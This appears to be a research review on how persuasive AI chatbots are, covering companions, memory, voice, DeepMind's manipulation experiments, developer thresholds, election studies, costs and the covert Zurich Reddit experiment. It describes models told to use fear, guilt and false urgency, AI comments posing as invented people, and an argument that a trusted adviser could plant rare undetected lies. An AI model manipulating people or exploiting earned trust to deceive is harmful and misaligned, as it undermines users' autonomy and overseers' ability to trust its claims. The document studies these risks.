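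Some ways of persuading may also not depend on the number of facts. Chen and colleagues had one model identify ten strategies in samples of the conversations and another rate all 4,790 conversations for each strategy. The use of named sources and numbers had no detectable association with changes of opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. Each extra point on the five-point rating for this strategy was associated with a 0.38-point larger change on the five-point opinion scale. GPT-5 suggested concrete actions most when it had the plain prompt.

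It is unclear whether suggesting an action changes people's opinions, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once it has persuaded the listener. An experiment could settle this by randomly instructing some chatbots to propose an action and others not to. If the suggestions themselves changed opinions, models could become more persuasive by adding only a sentence or two.

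## What stronger forms of persuasion are expected, and which have been tested?

Most of the results so far come from studies in which strangers have one typed conversation. People who expect AI to become far more persuasive are usually thinking of other situations, such as a companion that someone talks to every day for a year, or an assistant whose advice has nearly always turned out to be right. The limits on how much one short conversation can persuade someone may not apply in these cases.

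### Why some people expect a much larger effect

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He didn't define the term. Within three years models met one possible definition, by persuading people better than experts did in typed conversation. Experiments have shown nothing close to superhuman persuasion in the stronger sense of getting almost anyone to do almost anything.

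*Artificial Influence* (2023), by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, gives reasons to expect stronger persuasion but reports no experiments. They suggested that increasingly human-like systems may form lasting relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result. They also expected AI to make large-scale personalised persuasion possible.

One reason to expect stronger persuasion is that an AI system can talk with each person for as many hours as they want. A friend or partner probably shapes someone's views more than any leaflet does, but a campaign can't spend that much time with every voter. Persuasion is also convenient to train, because a conversation lasts minutes and a developer can measure its result immediately. A developer training a system to run a company might wait months to find out whether it did well.

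An evolutionary argument on the other side is that anyone whom strangers could easily talk into harmful choices would have been at a disadvantage throughout human history, so people should be hard to persuade in short encounters with someone they have no reason to trust. This agrees with Mercier's view that people are vigilant listeners. But the argument is less reassuring about companions and advisers, because people have always had to rely on those they know. The case for a large gap is therefore strongest for long relationships with a trusted system, which are also the hardest to study in an experiment.

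### Planning over weeks

A persuader that can hold several conversations with someone, rather than just one, can drop the arguments that failed, ask for a small commitment before a large one, and return when the news makes its case look stronger.

Repeated conversations could also make up for the fading of persuasive effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI moved opinion by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained five to ten months later. If ten conversations each left another 1.9 points, the lasting change would be 19 points. If each left 30% less than the one before, the total would be about 6. The study can't show which estimate is closer, because the researchers measured the lasting effect of single conversations.

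*MERIT* (2026) describes research on persuasive dialogue as largely limited to single sessions. It introduces a dataset with more than ten years of interactions for each persona, who negotiates over vehicles as their circumstances change. The researchers generated the chance events that drive these changes, so the dataset can help to train a long-term persuader but doesn't show that real people would respond to one.

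*Talk2AI* (2026) is closer to what is needed. It had people discuss one topic (climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation) with the same model over four weeks, and measured persuasion at every session. These measurements could show whether a third conversation adds to the effect of the first two. To find out what planning adds, researchers would also have to compare a model that prepares for later sessions with one that starts afresh each time.

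Training a model to plan over a month is much harder than training it to persuade someone in one conversation. Liu, Shen and colleagues used 14,400 simulated conversations to train a persuader over six turns. The same number of month-long relationships, with 20 sessions each, would take 288,000 sessions, and each relationship would still produce only one final result. Most researchers working with paid participants couldn't collect that much data, but a company with millions of regular users could, so the difficulty may not protect people for long. The claim that such training would produce a much better persuader is an assumption based on the results of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

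### Companions and attachment

The companion argument is that people become attached to an AI system and that this attachment then makes them easier to persuade. Researchers have good evidence that people become attached, but very little that attachment makes them easier to persuade.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran the main experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Using the steering method described earlier, they made some versions seek a relationship with the user by expressing emotions, claiming life experiences and showing interest in the person, and made others avoid one by being cold and formal. The table shows how much higher people scored with the relationship-seeking versions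 than with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | Difference in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | 4.9 |
| Reliance, including acting on the AI's advice | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 |

Reliance, the measure closest to persuasion, showed one of the smallest differences. People found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful. They initially found these versions 11 points more engaging, but the lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, attachment grew, with sadness at the end of conversations rising over the month.

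The experiment came close to testing political persuasion, because Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss British policy debates instead of personal matters. Their main results cover attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, but not whether participants' opinions on those policies moved towards the model's.

One belief did change with repeated contact. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were more inclined to think that AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. But these models talked as though they had feelings, so people may have come to accept a claim they heard every day, on a subject where the model might seem to have inside knowledge. They wouldn't necessarily believe what it told them about pensions or immigration.

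The effects of relationship-seeking on attachment peaked at a moderate setting, and the most intensely relationship-seeking model put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway to the setting with the largest effects. In the American sample of *CompanionSim* (2026), women liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots behaved like companions, while men's ratings did not change significantly. Claiming to have a relationship with the user was among the behaviours that lowered ratings most consistently.

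The second step therefore rests mainly on an analogy with human friendship. People do listen to their friends, but friends also share their circumstances, face consequences for bad advice and know other people who can vouch for them. In the flood-barrier experiment, people with more emotional trust in the assistant moved less towards its view, which is a reason not to assume the analogy holds. But the experiment covered only one short chat, so it provides little evidence about a bond that has lasted for months.

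### Memory and detailed knowledge of the listener

A system that remembers every conversation with a person could in principle learn what they fear, whom they respect and which kinds of evidence they accept. It could predict how they would respond to an argument before using it.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested simple versions of this at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey about their life and personality, and a third received no information about them.

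People felt closer to all three chatbots as the days passed and became more willing to take their advice. Neither memory nor the profile made the feeling of closeness grow faster. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised chatbots than from the one without personalisation, by more than a third of a standard deviation. This was true even of the chatbot with memory, which had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so the researchers suspect that the instructions on how to personalise caused the gap. The chatbot with the survey profile later made up about half of it.

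The study also tested whether personalisation made people trust the AI too much. After the last session, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Neither form of personalisation made them accept more of the impossible suggestions. People who had used the chatbot with memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and was not corrected for the number of tests.

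Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the increase in closeness came from AI and how much came from a week of thinking about relationships or answering the same questions repeatedly. It does separate the effect of memory from that of repeated contact, and memory added little. Kirk and colleagues found much the same over four weeks. Participants noticed when the model remembered them, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it didn't, but the memory left most other measures unchanged.

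These results fit the gain of 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found from personalising political conversations. However, the chatbots that Akbulut, Kirk and their colleagues tested had not been trained to use personal information to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues did train some models to do this, but only within single conversations. Akbulut and colleagues also found that people's disclosures increased faster with the chatbot that had memory. Memory might therefore help a persuader more after months, when people have told it more, than after five days, but nobody knows how much more.

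### Voice and video

Speech conveys emotion and hesitation, and a familiar voice may be easier to trust than text. Video adds a face and could include convincing fake footage.

OpenAI tested how persuasive AI speech was before it released GPT-4o in 2024. The model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, describes an experiment with more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. They either heard a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation, with either a human or an AI voice. The AI clips shifted opinion 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations shifted it 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later, the effects of both the AI clips and the AI conversations were close to zero.

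Much newer models have since beaten expert persuaders in text, so GPT-4o's result is a poor guide to how persuasive current models could be when speaking. Chen and colleagues compared AI text with videos of human advocates, so they didn't test this either.

Speech may also reduce the AI's lead over people, even if it makes both more persuasive. The human debaters in the contests with AI typed 54 words every 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, while people speak at around 150. The AI's average message of 294 words would take about two minutes to say aloud, compared with 75 seconds to read. Speech would therefore free people from typing and slow the flow of information that seems to have given the AI its edge.

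Fake footage might persuade people more than a pleasant voice would, because it looks like direct evidence. But a persuader can already invent a statistic in text, and telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive in the UK study. People might find a fake video more convincing than a fake number, or they might come to distrust video altogether, so claims of a large gain from video are currently assumptions.

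### Many agents that seem to agree

When several people independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement is good evidence for it. Ten copies of one model can appear to agree in the same way, but their agreement isn't good evidence because the copies aren't independent.

Suppose someone thinks a claim is 30% likely, and one honest, informed person's support should multiply the odds by 1.5. Hearing from one such person raises the probability to 39%. Hearing from five independent people multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and raises it to 76%. If the five are copies of the same model, 39% is nearer the right answer. A listener who arrives at 76% has reasoned correctly but miscounted the independent sources.

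The effect on people looks weaker so far. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants talked about eating habits with an AI agent that argued a case and, in most conditions, a second agent that listened and responded. When the second agent came to agree after some introductory small talk, participants' attitudes changed by 0.625 points more on the study's own scale than when it kept disagreeing.

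Comparing a convinced partner with no partner is a more relevant test of the title's claim. A lone persuader did 0.358 points better than one whose partner held out. That leaves a gain of only about 0.27 points from adding a convinced partner, which was not statistically significant. Without the small talk, the convinced partner appears to have added nothing. The evidence is clearer that visible disagreement makes persuasion less effective, so anyone who wanted to simulate a consensus would have to keep dissenters out.

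People also give less weight to agreement when they think it comes from a machine. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) put people and AI agents in groups whose members talked in pairs over 40 rounds and gradually settled on shared expressions. Participants were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they took for an AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group. Little is at stake in choosing an expression, so people might resist more on a matter they care about. Still, the result suggests that recognising AI agents offers less protection when they are common.

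### Advisers with a good record

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues that people will have practical reasons to believe an AI, and that it is wrong to assume a reluctant listener, as most of the routes described so far do. If a system has given someone excellent advice for a year, it is in their interest to believe what it tells them next, and people who check everything will work more slowly than those who don't.

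The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Checking a claim is worthwhile when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes half an hour. If the adviser is wrong once in 50 claims, it makes sense to check only claims where an error would cost more than 25 hours. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the threshold rises to 500 hours. The better the adviser, the more its user should accept without looking.

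An adviser that rarely deceives could exploit this. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims in a year, ten of them deliberately false, and the user checks a random 5%. The chance that the user checks none of the false claims is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Checking 20% would reduce it to about 11%. A sensible user would also check the most consequential claims more often, which helps if they have a source independent of the adviser.

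No AI in the experiments with people described so far built up a good record and then used it to deceive. Akbulut and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot as more competent each day, though it wasn't trying to mislead them. They also cite work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. That shows people act on AI advice, but not that they would do so against their own interests.

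Other findings suggest trust has limits. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI gave bad reasons for it. In the conspiracy dialogues, the AI had far less effect when it could only say that a theory was false. In the quiz with financial rewards, people followed Claude less often after resisting one of its wrong answers. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time in that quiz, so it never built a record of accuracy it could exploit.

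A better experiment would let people use an adviser for several weeks on questions they can check, then have it mislead them about one they can't, and compare its success with that of an equally articulate but unfamiliar adviser. The argument gives a sound reason why people trust good advisers, but no one has tested how far that trust extends. People who rely on an assistant for tax and travel advice may still decide for themselves how to vote.

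### Whether the advantages add up

A real system could be a companion, an adviser and a good speaker at once. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen (2025) divides influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, and notes that they often occur together. For instance, a model might lie to persuade someone, or choose its arguments using what it has learned from a friendship with them.

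If five such advantages each raised the persuasive effect by 20% and didn't overlap, together they would multiply it by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Overlap would make the total smaller, and the four-week experiment showed signs of it. People felt that a relationship-seeking model knew them better even when it had no memory of earlier chats, so its friendly manner already provided part of what memory was supposed to add.

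Gausen also reports that AI systems did better than people at extracting secrets in games with 16,000 participants, who had an incentive not to share information with an AI. This is evidence that deception can change what people do even when they are on their guard. But the players weren't defending a belief, and one wrong guess about who they were talking to could have lost them the game.

### Does telling a model to manipulate make it more effective?

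Many warnings assume that a system free to exploit fear, guilt or self-doubt would be more persuasive than one that argues fairly. Google DeepMind tested this assumption in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026. It ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, and a choice between two invented food supplements.

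Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either chatting with the model for at least five turns or flipping over cards with short written arguments. Both the model and the cards favoured one side.

The model received one of two prompts, both of which gave it a hidden goal. The first instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue that goal. The second did not ask for these tactics, and instructed it not to invent information or deceive the participant.

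The researchers measured how often the model tried to manipulate people separately from whether it succeeded. To count the attempts, they had another model look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, invented urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for them and in 8.8% when it didn't.

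They counted changes of belief and two kinds of action as successes. The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who at first leaned against the promoted option.

| Subject and outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49 | 46 | 31 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40 | 39 | 34 |
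| Policy: gave up some bonus as a donation | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Finance: changed sides | 65 | 62 | 35 |
| Finance: asked to see a financial adviser | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Finance: invested some bonus | 62 | 60 | 52 |
| Health: changed sides | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Health: asked to see a health adviser | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Health: gave up some bonus for a trial | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In the policy conversations, the prompt more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative tactics but made no significant difference to any outcome. Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since people were less likely to be persuaded in conversations that included them. People were more likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because the listener is already resisting.

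The counts of tactics are also rough. The judging model correctly classified 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones, on which human judges also disagreed with each other.

Health was the exception, as the prompt to manipulate raised the share of participants who changed sides from 41% to 55%. The researchers suspect that the model's built-in caution about health made its conversation dull, and participants found it repetitive. They rated the model as more knowledgeable when it was told to manipulate (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8). The prompt may therefore have worked partly by making the model less cautious, not only through manipulation.

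Actions changed much less than beliefs. In finance, the model told to manipulate got 30 percentage points more people to change sides than the cards did, but only 10 points more to invest their bonus. Participants invested in whatever mix of funds they had settled on, so the 10-point gap may mean that chatting made them more confident, not that they followed the model. In policy, the gap was 18 points for changing sides, 7 for the petition and under 3 for donations, and the donation gap could be due to chance. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found that a conversation's effect on attitudes didn't predict its effect on actions.

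The researchers conclude that manipulation worked best in finance and worst in health, but this depends heavily on the cards used for comparison. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted option, the cards moved 17% at least halfway to the end of the scale in finance and 58% in health, while the model told to manipulate moved 49% and 59%. The model looks far more powerful in finance because the finance cards were weak, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

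Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. But the researchers pooled the chats with the cards for this comparison, so it shows only that participants in India changed their views and committed money at different rates in general, not whether the AI was more or less effective there.

The study is good evidence that telling a capable model to use manipulative tactics makes it little more persuasive than when it argues for one side without them. It doesn't rule out that more skilful manipulation would work better. The researchers listed tactics in a prompt but did not train the model to find out which ones work on whom. They also didn't test speech or companionship.

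### How developers define a dangerous level

In September 2025, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards under its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect severe, large-scale harm. DeepMind concluded in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached this threshold.

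The definition doesn't specify how many points or percent would count as substantial. The experiments can't easily supply a figure, because researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm. Neither of the invented funds was fraudulent, and neither supplement was poisonous. Someone has to judge how a shift of 30 percentage points in a harmless choice would translate into, for example, the share of people who could be talked out of a medical treatment.

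OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. A "medium" rating meant a model was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a respected newspaper. "High" meant it was comparable to someone who could change the course of a country. "Critical" meant it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and its successor o1 as medium.

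In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It reserved the new framework for severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. It planned to address persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products for political manipulation and by investigating misuse. OpenAI was deciding which harms belong in the framework, not reporting that models had stopped becoming more persuasive.

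European law also focuses on harm. The DeepMind researchers note that the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They argue that developers should measure manipulative behaviour as well, because it can be observed before a model is released. However, in their own results, a model's use of manipulative tactics was a poor guide to whether people changed their minds.

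OpenAI's old levels of persuasion would be hard to apply to the newest results. Beating champion debaters is clearly beyond the level of an ordinary opinion piece, but no experiment of this kind could establish whether a model was comparable to someone who changes a country. It is easier to see that the models were far from the highest level, which is convincing almost anyone to act against their own interest. In the contests with experts, 48% of people who began opposed to a policy ended up supporting it, and they gave up nothing by changing their answer.

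## Do the effects carry over from paid experiments to ordinary life?

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far had agreed to take part, and most were paid to read what the model wrote. A political campaign has to start earlier. It must reach people, get them to start a conversation and stay in it, and change their view. The change must then last until it matters and affect what they do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that most research measures only whether people accept a message once they have received it. The steps multiply:

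effect per person targeted = reach × conversation × change of view × persistence × action.

Suppose a campaign targets a million people before a referendum. The table shows what happens to them at each step, using two invented rates and three based on experiments by Chen and colleagues.

| Step | Rate | Source of the rate | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign's ad reaches the person | 50% | Invented | 500,000 |
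| The person writes at least two messages to the chatbot | 0.88% | Test on Facebook's parent company, Meta | 4,420 |
| The conversation wins the person over | 13% | Survey experiment | 575 |
| The change lasts five weeks | 38% | Same experiment | 221 |
| The person votes accordingly | 50% | Invented | 111 |

The effect is 13 percentage points per conversation but 0.011 points per person targeted, which is more than a thousand times smaller. Doubling any one rate would double the number of votes, but some rates can rise further than others. Getting everyone who saw the ad to talk to the chatbot would multiply the number of votes by 113, compared with less than eight if the chatbot won over everyone it talked to.

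The calculation assumes that people who respond to an ad are as persuadable as paid participants. They may not be, because people who choose to argue with a political chatbot could be unusually curious or stubborn.

### Did only 73 people in 8,000 agree to talk?

The conversation rate in the table comes from a finding that writers often repeat. In the version given by Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI for a dollar.

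For their cost study, Chen and colleagues bought a Meta ad offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. Many of the other 8,151 probably scrolled past without reading the ad, and some may have suspected a scam, so they didn't necessarily refuse to discuss politics.

The figure is therefore a response rate for one ad, and a different invitation might do better. An earlier ad without payment produced 55 conversations for $199.74 in advertising, while the paid version produced 102 for $96.35 in advertising plus $168 in gift cards. But the researchers note that surveys run by universities usually get more responses than others, so a party's ad might do worse.

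People who do start talking to a chatbot often continue. Nearly three-quarters of those who wrote one message to the Meta chatbot wrote a second. Participants in the UK study of 707 political positions also continued well beyond the required two turns, although they had set aside time for a paid task. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that paid survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

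### Election experiments in the US, Canada and Poland

Most of the large effects in earlier sections were on opinions about policies, which many people have thought little about. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* in December 2025, tested whether a chatbot could change opinions of candidates. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections.

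The effects were small in the US presidential race. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that the effect also reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

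Americans had heard about Trump for years and probably knew much less about psychedelics policy, so a few new facts could make more difference on the ballot measure. But this doesn't explain why Canadians and Poles changed their views more than Americans did, since they were also choosing between well-known parties or candidates. Weaker party loyalty is one possible reason.

The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect of ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but was substantially larger than he would expect from campaign ads. This comparison covers only people who receive the ad or have the conversation. It doesn't account for how much easier it is for a campaign to deliver a television ad, since viewers only have to keep watching.

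Participants also knew that they were talking to an AI and that it would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. An AI that hid this might therefore be more persuasive, but in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human.

Who appears to control the AI may matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. People may see a university's chatbot as neutral, but they won't see one paid for by a political party that way. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, suggests that the AI may have seemed more neutral to participants in a scientific study than it would elsewhere.

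In real elections, people hear from opposing campaigns. If both parties use equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect could cancel out. Most experiments use one persuader and no opponent, so they measure what a campaign could gain if its rivals did not respond.

### What remains after a month

In the UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 42% of the effect of a second set of GPT-4o conversations remained after a month, slightly more than the 36% mentioned earlier. Rand gave a higher figure of around half in an AFP report carried by Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained. If the average immediate effect was 2.7 points, the midpoint of the two results above, roughly 0.9 points remained.

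How much of the effect lasts also depends on how researchers measure it. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, the chatbot raised support for allowing illegal immigrants to pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points (38% of the effect) remained five weeks later. On the researchers' five-point index, which averages this question with two others about benefits for immigrants, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206, so 57% remained. The effect of a three-minute video of a teacher lasted about as well, falling from 0.349 to 0.196. Only about two-thirds of the participants answered the second survey.

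These follow-ups provide some evidence about ordinary life, because participants spent the intervening weeks hearing their usual news and arguments. The persistence step is therefore better tested than most of the others. A campaign could also reduce the loss by talking to people in the last few days before a vote, though its opponents would be competing for voters' attention then too.

### From a changed answer to a vote

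Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. Rand told AFP that about one in 25 Americans changed their answer after the conversation, compared with roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles. He added that stated voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

Some of the people who switched will have switched back by election day, and others won't vote. Even someone who keeps their new opinion may support the chatbot's candidate in a survey and then vote the way their family does. Researchers can often check official records to see whether someone voted, but they can't check for whom because the ballot is secret.

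Other actions are easier to observe, such as the donations in the fundraising contest that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The 50% in the last row of the worked example is still a guess, because none of these experiments measured how many lasting changes of opinion turn into votes.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign will care more about the cost of each additional vote than about the effect per person. Chen and colleagues estimated that cost by dividing the cost of a contact by its lasting effect.

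| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 invitation on Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The journal version gives the range for chatbots as $48 to $75. AI seems cheaper than advertising on these figures, but the comparison depends on how much of each effect carries over outside the experiment.

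Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how large the ads' real-world effect would be as a percentage of their effect in a survey. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduces a lasting effect of 5 points to 0.05 points. They kept the full 5 points for the chatbot, and acknowledge that this could overstate its effectiveness.

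With these assumptions, an ad costs $1 divided by the share of its effect that survives. That is $100 at 1% and about $7 at the experts' median of 14%. Advertising becomes cheaper than the cheapest chatbot once slightly more than 2% of its effect survives, so the study gives little reason to think chatbots were better value in 2025.

Newer models narrow the cost gap with advertising. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had about one and a half times the immediate effect of the immigration video. If that advantage lasted, the cost per vote on Prolific would fall from $48 to about $32. That is more than four times the experts' estimate of $7 for advertising, so chatbots would still cost more unless the experts were much too optimistic about ads.

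The researchers also considered how many votes each method could produce. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the US, enough for 5,500 votes if all of them talked to the chatbot. Showing the $1 Meta ad to 130 million Americans would produce an estimated 57,000 votes, equal to 0.044% of the people shown it. That is close to the 0.05% assumed for the YouTube ad, because a conversation has a much greater effect than an ad but few people who see the Meta ad go on to have one.

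### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the attention problem by using r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite objections. If a reply changes the poster's view, even slightly, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling anyone on the forum.

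In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For one group of comments, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

A short draft of the results gave the share of comments that earned a delta:

| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
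|---|---|
| AI with guessed personal details | 18% |
| AI with only the post itself | 17% |
| AI fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

As in the paid experiments, personal details added almost nothing and imitating successful messages did not help. These results are also rare evidence that AI can persuade people who are unpaid and don't know they are in a study.

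The sixfold lead over ordinary users is less informative. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but they did not randomly assign posts to receive either AI or human replies. Many human comments are short jokes, requests for clarification or late arrivals that the poster may never read, so a careful reply from anyone should beat the average. A delta also doesn't show how far the poster's view moved or how long the change lasted. The researchers did not test the false identities separately, so a made-up trauma may explain some of the effect that the draft attributes to the AI.

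The experiment also broke the forum's rules, which ban undisclosed AI comments. Nobody on the forum had consented, but the researchers told the model in their prompt that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the study and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without a further review.

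The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the results have not been peer reviewed and other researchers can't check the data.

### If AI is so persuasive, where are the effects?

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks the experiments have measured the easy part of persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he accepts that chatbots can persuade people who talk to them, but argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and shifting a view they already hold is even harder. He expects these difficulties to limit both harmful and beneficial uses for the foreseeable future.

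Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published two weeks after the US midterm elections of November 2026, that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology, he says, so if it worked we should see the results. His explanation, given in the essay's subtitle, is that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

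*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, also concludes that current systems probably don't out-persuade professionals outside the lab. But Linch is less certain, and considers AI's ability to persuade harder to measure than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch also counts capturing attention and building relationships as parts of persuasion. By that definition, a system that wins debates but can't attract an audience lacks part of the skill, and improving that part could make a large difference.

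For campaigns that have to find their own audience, the evidence on cost and response rates supports Simon's argument. Tadepalli's inference from missing results is weaker, because even a real effect would be very hard to see in an election. The worked example produced a change of 0.011 percentage points. A randomised trial comparing people the campaign targeted with people it didn't would need more than 300 million people in each group, which is more than the number of US voters, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

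Traditional campaigning has the same problem. Kalla and Broockman combined field experiments and found that the average effect of campaign contact on votes in general elections was close to zero, though campaigns still pay for it. An AI system could do as well as a good canvasser and still have no detectable effect on an election result.

Secret use would be even harder to notice. The Reddit experiment ran for four months. Reddit's systems blocked some of the accounts, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, which a government running a similar operation would have no reason to do.

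Slow adoption could also explain the lack of evidence. The results of the contests with debaters and canvassers appeared in a preprint in June 2026, less than five months before the midterms, when many campaigns had probably settled their plans. Campaigns may worry that a chatbot will invent a statistic in their name. But they have had access to capable chatbots since 2023, and professionals who expected chatbots to win votes cheaply would have had a strong reason to try them. Slow adoption therefore becomes a less convincing explanation with each election.

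Neither reply shows that large effects exist. Given both replies, the lack of evidence is a strong reason to doubt that AI has transformed elections, but only a weak reason to doubt that it has shifted a few votes. Huxiu reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan urges caution for a different reason, since earlier communication technologies caused similar alarm and many of the fears proved exaggerated.

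### People who start the conversation themselves

The attention argument is weakest for assistants that people already use, because nobody has to show those people an ad to reach them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. In a survey after the 2024 UK general election, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at AISI found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to inform their choice.

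Replacing the first two steps of the worked example with that 13% gives 130,000 conversations per million people instead of 4,420. If these were as persuasive as the conversations in the immigration experiment, they would yield 3,250 votes, about 29 times as many as before. AI companions that people talk to every day would avoid the attention problem in the same way.

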